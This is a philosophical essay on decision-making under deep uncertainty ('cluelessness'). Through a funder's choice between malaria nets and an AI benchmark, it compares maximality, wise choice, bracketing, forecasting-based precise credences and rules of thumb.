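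He argues that nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from the distant future, where even a minute change in the risk of extinction matters more than the benefit to the children. If the future could contain 10^14 people, changing that risk by one in a trillion is worth 100 lives. Nobody can say whether the nets raise or lower the risk by that much through their effects on population, growth and the environment. A reasonable set of probability assignments will therefore include at least one on which the wishes do more good, so maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer the nets.

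Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set has to be that wide. There is no accepted theory of how imprecise a person's beliefs should be, and the simplest proposal, that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, fails. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards heads, another equally biased towards tails. The coin's bias could be anything, yet the right credence in heads is exactly one half, because the urn is symmetrical. Mogensen therefore relies on an intuition about how little we know. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but does not know how to defend them.

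*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* points out that Mogensen doesn't argue directly for maximality over trusting one's intuitions. It adds that he understates our ignorance by leaving out aliens and undiscovered crucial considerations, which makes it easier for sceptics to reply that our beliefs needn't be so imprecise.

The rule excludes more when there are more options. Suppose the funder could also split the money, but the extra administration would cost the equivalent of ten lives. The split is worth between 0 and 160 lives. Neither the nets nor the benchmark beats it at every probability in the range, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin between them has the same average value as the split would have without the administrative cost, so the coin toss is better by ten lives whatever *h* is.

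An argument of this kind, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, won first prize in the competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, accepted that it could exclude many strategies but doubted that the remaining ones deserve much weight, since an option can be best on one probability assignment and terrible on another. The nets and the benchmark both remain, so the funder has avoided a bad compromise but still has to choose between them.

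### Whether beliefs should be sharp

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have a single probability for everything, because imprecise beliefs allow them to turn down a certain gain. His example uses two bets, but a funder could face the same problem. Suppose the funder's probability that a new AI law will pass ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. One project prepares for the law and is worth 15 units if it passes and −10 if it doesn't. Another prepares for the law's failure and has the opposite payoffs. The expected value of each ranges from −2.5 to 7.5, so maximality allows the funder to decline the first project and later decline the second. Funding both would have brought 5 units whether or not the law passed.

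One way out, which Mogensen mentions, is to accept that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Another is to change the rule and pick the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Under this rule, a funder who reasons backwards from the second project would fund both. In the original choice, this funder would buy the nets, which save 100 lives, because the benchmark might cause 80 deaths. But the rule makes people act as though their most pessimistic estimate were correct, and Mogensen doubts that rationality requires so much pessimism. The rule can even require people to pay to avoid free information.

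In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use a better answer, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's "wise choice", which has people compare whole plans before they start. Whatever the probability, declining both projects is worse than funding both, so the funder rules out declining both. A funder who declines the first project therefore has to fund the second.

Wise choice also handles the money pump, a series of swaps that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off. Suppose another donor offers to save five more children if the funder buys nets. The funder can't compare 105 lives with the benchmark, so may give up the offer and switch to the benchmark. The funder can't compare the benchmark with 100 lives either, so may then switch back to the nets, without the extra five. A wise chooser rejects that plan because keeping the offer was better on every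 probability assignment. The drawback is that the second choice depends on what the funder has already turned down, and some decision theorists hold that only the future should matter. That drawback seems minor, so these arguments give people with imprecise beliefs a good reason to plan ahead, but not to adopt precise beliefs.

Lewis has a more practical argument for precise probabilities, drawn from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about the politics of most of the 27 countries. None scheduled one, and he did about as well as the median forecaster on that question. Across many questions his error score was about 0.23 and the median forecaster's about 0.32, while answering 50% every time would give 0.5. Someone whose probability for a referendum ranged from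 5% to 60% could not have said whether to take an even bet against it, and so might have passed up a profitable bet.

Lewis adds that rounding forecasts into a few broad bands makes them less accurate, especially forecasts by the best forecasters. So people's fine distinctions contain information even when they can't justify them. As he says, this is weak evidence against imprecise credences, because a rounded number is still a single number. The questions also resolved within a year or so. Some questions about the benchmark could also be resolved that soon, such as whether companies would train on it, but nobody has scored forecasts of its effect on the whole future.

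He also objects that imprecise credences can prevent learning. If someone's credences about an unfamiliar coin cover every probability between 0 and 1, no number of tosses will narrow the range, because for any later opinion, the set contains a starting opinion that would lead to it. Under maximality, one dissenting member of the imaginary committee can veto every comparison, so a funder whose set includes one assignment that barely responds to evidence could read many studies favouring the benchmark and remain undecided.

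The veto also makes small changes in the range matter too much. If the funder's range is 0.56 to 0.75, both options are permissible, but if it is 0.57 to 0.75, the funder has to choose the benchmark. Nobody knows the bounds of their own beliefs that precisely. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) argues for rules that change more gradually, such as comparing the midpoints of the two ranges. One of its formulas divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. With the original range, the benchmark's midpoint is 80 lives and the nets' is 100, so the result is −20/160, or −0.125, a slight preference for the nets.

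Mogensen, who also judged the competition, found Vinding's objections to maximality strong but was unsure what a degree of preference means when the question is simply which option to prefer. Clifton doubted that people know the edges of their beliefs well enough to calculate even a degree. The midpoint is less sensitive to those edges than maximality is, but it is still the average of two invented limits, so it is no less invented than they are.

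### Paying for a better guess

Lewis would have the funder settle on a credence and then ask how easily it might change. He calls a credence fragile if more thought or evidence would probably move it, and resilient if it wouldn't. A credence of 50% that a tossed coin will land heads is resilient, and so is the judgment that crossing the road now is as likely to lead to a future dictator as crossing in five seconds. A credence of 55% that the benchmark would help is fragile, because nobody has yet looked carefully at what happened after earlier benchmarks.

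At 55%, the benchmark is worth 80 lives and the nets are worth 100, so the nets are better. But a study might be equally likely to move the funder's estimate to 65% or 45%. After the higher result, the funder would choose the benchmark, then worth 240 lives. After the lower one, the funder would choose the nets, still worth 100. The average is 170 lives. If both benefits shrink in proportion to the money left after the study, it is worth spending up to 41% of the budget, or about $120,000, on the study. A study that could only move the estimate to 54% or 56% would be worthless, because the funder would choose the nets either way.

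The study can also help someone whose credence is a range. Evidence strong enough to raise a range of 0.45–0.65 to about 0.57–0.75 would settle the choice in favour of the benchmark. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower the range to about 0.34–0.53, which would settle the choice in favour of the nets. So the case for research does not depend on sharp credences, although Lewis presents research as an alternative to imprecise ones.

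This is good advice as long as the research is likely to change the decision. Lewis thinks people have spent too much effort measuring how many children's lives the nets save and too little on questions such as whether economic growth is good in the long run. He concedes that years of thinking about growth might change his best guess a lot but reduce his uncertainty only a little. If investigation revealed an endless series of considerations that kept reversing the answer, he would be roughly indifferent to the far effects, as in simple cluelessness.

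Phil Trammell has suggested that every hard question has an initial period of thinking during which people's guesses are no better than random. This period might last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the success of quick forecasts as a sign that it is usually short. That inference is reasonable for questions like those in forecasting contests, but much weaker for questions about the far future.

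### Hard questions and hopeless ones

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, thinks people confuse finding a question difficult with being clueless about it. A question is difficult for someone who hasn't reached a conclusion and can't predict where further inquiry would lead. Being clueless, in the philosophers' sense, means holding that nobody could realistically form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. Chappell considers that an extremely strong claim and says the usual examples show only that a question is difficult. He would have the funder think hard about the benchmark, reach a tentative judgment and act on it, accepting that it might be wrong.

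He also rejects the inference from "any precise number would be arbitrary" to "no precise number is correct". In his view, the evidence may support one credence best even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. Philosophers still hold beliefs, even though they have no general procedure for finding true answers either.

DiGiovanni requires people to expect that an idealised version of themselves would rank one option higher. Chappell objects with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. You like an Alpine holiday and a beach holiday in such different ways that you can't rank them, even if somebody adds $20 to one. Two closed bags each hold a ticket for one of the holidays, but you don't know which is where, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. You know you won't be able to rank the contents once you look inside, but you should still take the bag with the money. Hare concludes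 that people shouldn't always defer to what they would think if they knew more. Chappell infers that the nets' visible benefit can still determine the choice when we can't assess the invisible effects.

A commenter replied that an idealised agent is one who reasons better, not one who has more information. The holidays also differ from the funder's choice in a more basic way. Either ticket could equally well be in either bag, so swapping the bags changes nothing except the $20. The nets and the benchmark aren't interchangeable like this, because they affect the future through different mechanisms. Hare's example justifies choosing by the visible benefit when the unknown effects are symmetrical, but symmetrical effects cancel anyway. Chappell himself says that matters are less straightforward when people see considerations on both sides and don't know how to weigh them, and that they then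 have to make a judgment call.

To guide such calls, Chappell proposes that short-term value predicts long-term value. Saving lives and giving people more freedom to pursue their goals are more likely to have good distant effects than bad ones, though there are many exceptions. This would support funding the nets over doing nothing, and Chappell thinks it explains why nobody should regard nuclear war as equally likely to turn out well or badly. But the benchmark has visible benefits too, so the funder would need to know which option's visible benefits better predict long-term value.

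The commenter also imagined an "Anti-Richard" who knows everything Richard Chappell knows but judges that a nuclear war would be good overall, because the survivors might become more careful or aliens with better values might replace humanity. The commenter asked why anyone should trust either of them more than a coin flip. Chappell answered that one has to judge which claims are more credible, as in every other philosophical dispute. The commenter replied that judgments about sandwiches and the danger of cliffs have a track record, unlike judgments about the far future.

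The commenter has the stronger argument about the whole future. An essayist writing as Impartial Partially similarly argues that building a paperclip factory clearly increases the number of paperclips nearby, but whether it increases the total number that will ever exist could be debated at length. But Chappell is right that difficulty alone doesn't establish cluelessness, and much of the funder's uncertainty concerns the next ten years, a timescale on which judgments have a track record.

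### Bracketing

Bracketing is the attempt to turn "choose by the effects you can weigh" into an exact rule. Kollin and colleagues begin with a set of beneficiaries. For any group *J* of them, let *V*(*a*, *J*) be the group's expected total welfare under option *a*, on a given probability assignment. The rule has four parts:

1. Option *a* is better than *b* for *J* if *V*(*a*, *J*) is at least as high as *V*(*b*, *J*) on every probability assignment in the set, and higher on at least one.
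2. *J* is a bracket-set if one option is better for it, or if the two are equal on every assignment.
3. A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it.
4. Choose *a* over *b* if *a* is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

The nets are clearly better for the 100 children, but neither option is clearly better for all eight billion people together. The rule is then applied to the maximal bracket-sets, which are the largest groups for which one option is still clearly better. If *h* were 0.65, the benchmark would save one life in expectation for every 33 million people, so the funder can add about 3.3 billion other people to the 100 children before the benchmark could outweigh the nets. The nets are better for every maximal bracket-set here, so they are the better choice under the rule.

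The rule doesn't always give an answer. Suppose one project helps Ana if there is a flood, the other helps Luis if there isn't, and the probability of a flood could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Project | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ana gains 1 | Nobody gains |
| Second | Nobody gains | Luis gains 1 |

The first project is better for Ana, and the second is better for Luis. Neither is better for the two of them together, because the comparison depends on whether a flood is more likely than not. Ana alone and Luis alone are each a maximal bracket-set, and a different project is better for each, so the rule permits either project.

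Bracketing the benchmark's wider effects is different from claiming that they sum to zero. A funder who claimed that would set *h* at exactly 0.5 and would also buy the nets, but would have to switch to the benchmark if new evidence raised *h* to 0.57. The same evidence would move the bracketing funder's range to about 0.52–0.71, which still leaves the choice open, so that funder would keep buying nets. If the whole range rose above 0.5625, everyone together would form a bracket-set, and the rule would choose the benchmark. Bracketing can therefore support speculative work, and it favours the nets here only because the funder doesn't know which option is better overall.

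Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing generally favours near-term work, because we are usually more ignorant about distant effects. Ben West has objected that many people expect AI to endanger those who receive the nets within their own lifetimes. DiGiovanni, a co-author, replied that the timing matters only if somebody can name a project that lowers the risk in expectation, and that animal welfare work might still do more good for those who remain in the calculation. The conclusion therefore depends on *h* again, and someone who thinks that safety work clearly helps has no reason to bracket it.

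Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, because each comparison may leave out different people. Kollin and colleagues avoid the resulting money pumps by first excluding any plan that wise choice excludes and then bracketing among the rest. They admit that their method may undervalue research, because it fixes the groups at the start, although a study might later make it possible to count some of the people left out. This is a serious gap for the funder, since buying a study may be the best option.

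### How the grouping changes the answer

The biggest difficulty is deciding what the beneficiaries are. If they are people, which is the obvious choice, the rule gives no answer, as with Ana and Luis. Different people will be born depending on whether the funder buys nets or pays for the benchmark. The happy people who would exist only if it buys nets form a group that favours the nets, and those who would exist only if it pays for the benchmark form a group that favours the benchmark.

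Kollin and colleagues suggest grouping effects by region of space and time instead. A particular square mile in the year 3000 might contain happy people whichever option the funder chooses, and nobody knows which option makes that likelier, so the region drops out. The regions where children need nets still count, because the effects there are clear. This gives the answer most people want, but regions have no interests, which weakens the moral case for grouping effects this way. Clifton, a co-author, finds it unfortunate that the grouping with the better moral rationale probably gives less guidance.

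Effects on animals raise a similar problem. If children who survive malaria grow up to eat meat, the farmed chickens that suffer as a result may form a group whose interests clearly count against the nets. Under bracketing, the funder cannot ignore these effects merely because they are indirect.

Impartial Partially defended a person-centred version in August 2026, in an essay that shared second prize in the competition. Kollin and colleagues had already described and rejected this version, which they call bottom-up bracketing. It means looking at people one at a time, leaving out everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adding up the effects on the rest. The next table shows why they rejected it. As before, the probability of a flood could be anything from 0 to 1, and the numbers show the welfare of three people.

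| Option | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| *b* | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option *b* gives a total of 20 whatever happens, and option *a* only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for the second person or for the third. The bottom-up version leaves both people out and chooses *a* because of the first person's single unit. The group-based version chooses *b* because all three people together form a bracket-set.

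In his comments as a judge, DiGiovanni summarises the defence as the claim that altruistic reasons come from individuals. Only the first person has a complaint about either choice, and on this view it should not be overridden for the sake of a total that isn't anybody's welfare. DiGiovanni said that the essay made him more favourable to the bottom-up version. Still, nine units that somebody is certain to receive is a lot to give up for this principle, and a funder who cares how much good the money does has reason to reject it.

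The person-centred version also has the grouping problem. Mogensen commented that the answer may depend on how we identify people, and DiGiovanni expected clear benefits to some future people and clear harms to others, with no way to weigh them against each other. Impartial Partially accepts that there may be no answer in such cases, and is open to counting moments of a person's life instead of whole lives. The funder could then leave out a child's distant future and keep the next few years. That would make guidance easier to get, but it would also make the choice of unit look even more convenient.

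### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni has also applied bracketing to moral views, in a proposal called metanormative bracketing. Without something like it, cluelessness under one moral view can leave the whole decision unsettled. Suppose the funder gives 90% of the weight to a view that counts all consequences and 10% to the view that we should help people whom we can reliably help. Suppose also that the two views' scores are comparable, and that the second favours the nets by 100 units. On the first view, the nets' advantage over the benchmark ranges from −140 to 180. The weighted average then ranges from −116 to 172, so the funder is still undecided, even though the second view favours the nets and the first favours neither option.

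Metanormative bracketing finds the largest sets of views that together yield a verdict. Here the only such set is the second view alone, so the funder buys the nets. The method also gives DiGiovanni a general rule for rejecting obvious cruelty, such as kicking a puppy, on grounds of conscience when total consequences give no verdict.

A problem arises when a funder also gives some weight to the view that people should use sharp best guesses and count everyone who may ever live. On that view, the difference between the two options could be trillions of lives, which would outweigh everything else. DiGiovanni denies that these trillions belong on the same scale as the children, because he thinks the reasons for such sharp guesses are much weaker. He accepts that someone could reasonably disagree, so his method moves the dispute about sharp credences to the question of scale without ending it.

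The grouping problem arises here too. Kuutti Lappalainen, another competitor, described an engineer who must decide whether to report a dangerous product flaw to the press or internally. If the engineer weighs two moral views, consequentialism and virtue ethics, both actions are permissible. If each view is split into two narrower ones, only one action is permissible. DiGiovanni argues that the worst acts stay forbidden however the views are divided. That is plausible for an act like kicking puppies, but the choice between nets and a benchmark is much closer, so the division could easily decide it.

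### Rules of thumb and the altruist of 1800

Ordinary people rarely do any of this. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that it is often rational to make everyday decisions using simple heuristics that ignore most information about the distant future. A funder who followed the rule "choose the best-measured benefit" would buy the nets without further analysis. They also criticise imprecise credences because the rules for acting on them permit too many choices. Kollin and colleagues reply that an account of someone's beliefs can be accurate even if it makes decisions inconvenient.

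A rule of thumb doesn't need a theory to support it if it has a good record. Doctors and firefighters use such rules successfully because they soon see the results. The rule about measured benefits has a good record of improving health over a few years, which is enough for a funder with that goal. It has no record of improving the whole future, so the funder can't claim that the nets are a better way to do that.

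Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, looks for heuristics with a longer record. He imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. The altruist knows nothing about modern economics, game theory, computing or most of biology, and would almost certainly not pick the specific issue that mattered most two centuries later. But the altruist might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone would be valuable. Tomasik suggests that promoting them may have been close to the best choice then and may be among the best now.

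Mogensen notes that the idea of deliberately shaping the future of civilisation arguably took hold only with Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and William Godwin in the 1790s, so few people before then would have tried. The record of such attempts is therefore about two centuries long, and we don't yet know their full effects. Better institutions and more knowledge made people healthier and richer, but they also led to nuclear weapons and AI. If either destroys humanity, the altruist's efforts will look much less successful.

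We also chose the list knowing how the two centuries went. Someone in 1800 might just as reasonably have included strengthening a benevolent empire. To test the heuristic fairly, historians would have to collect what people at the time recommended for the benefit of future generations and see how much of it turned out well.

Even a good result might not carry over. The altruist of 1800 had no way to cause human extinction by mistake, and later generations had time to correct bad ideas. A funder working shortly before superintelligence may not have that time. Tomasik's list is also not enough to choose between the two applications. The benchmark would add to knowledge and might help governments cooperate, but the same knowledge could speed up a race between companies. The funder would have to estimate *h* to say which is more likely.
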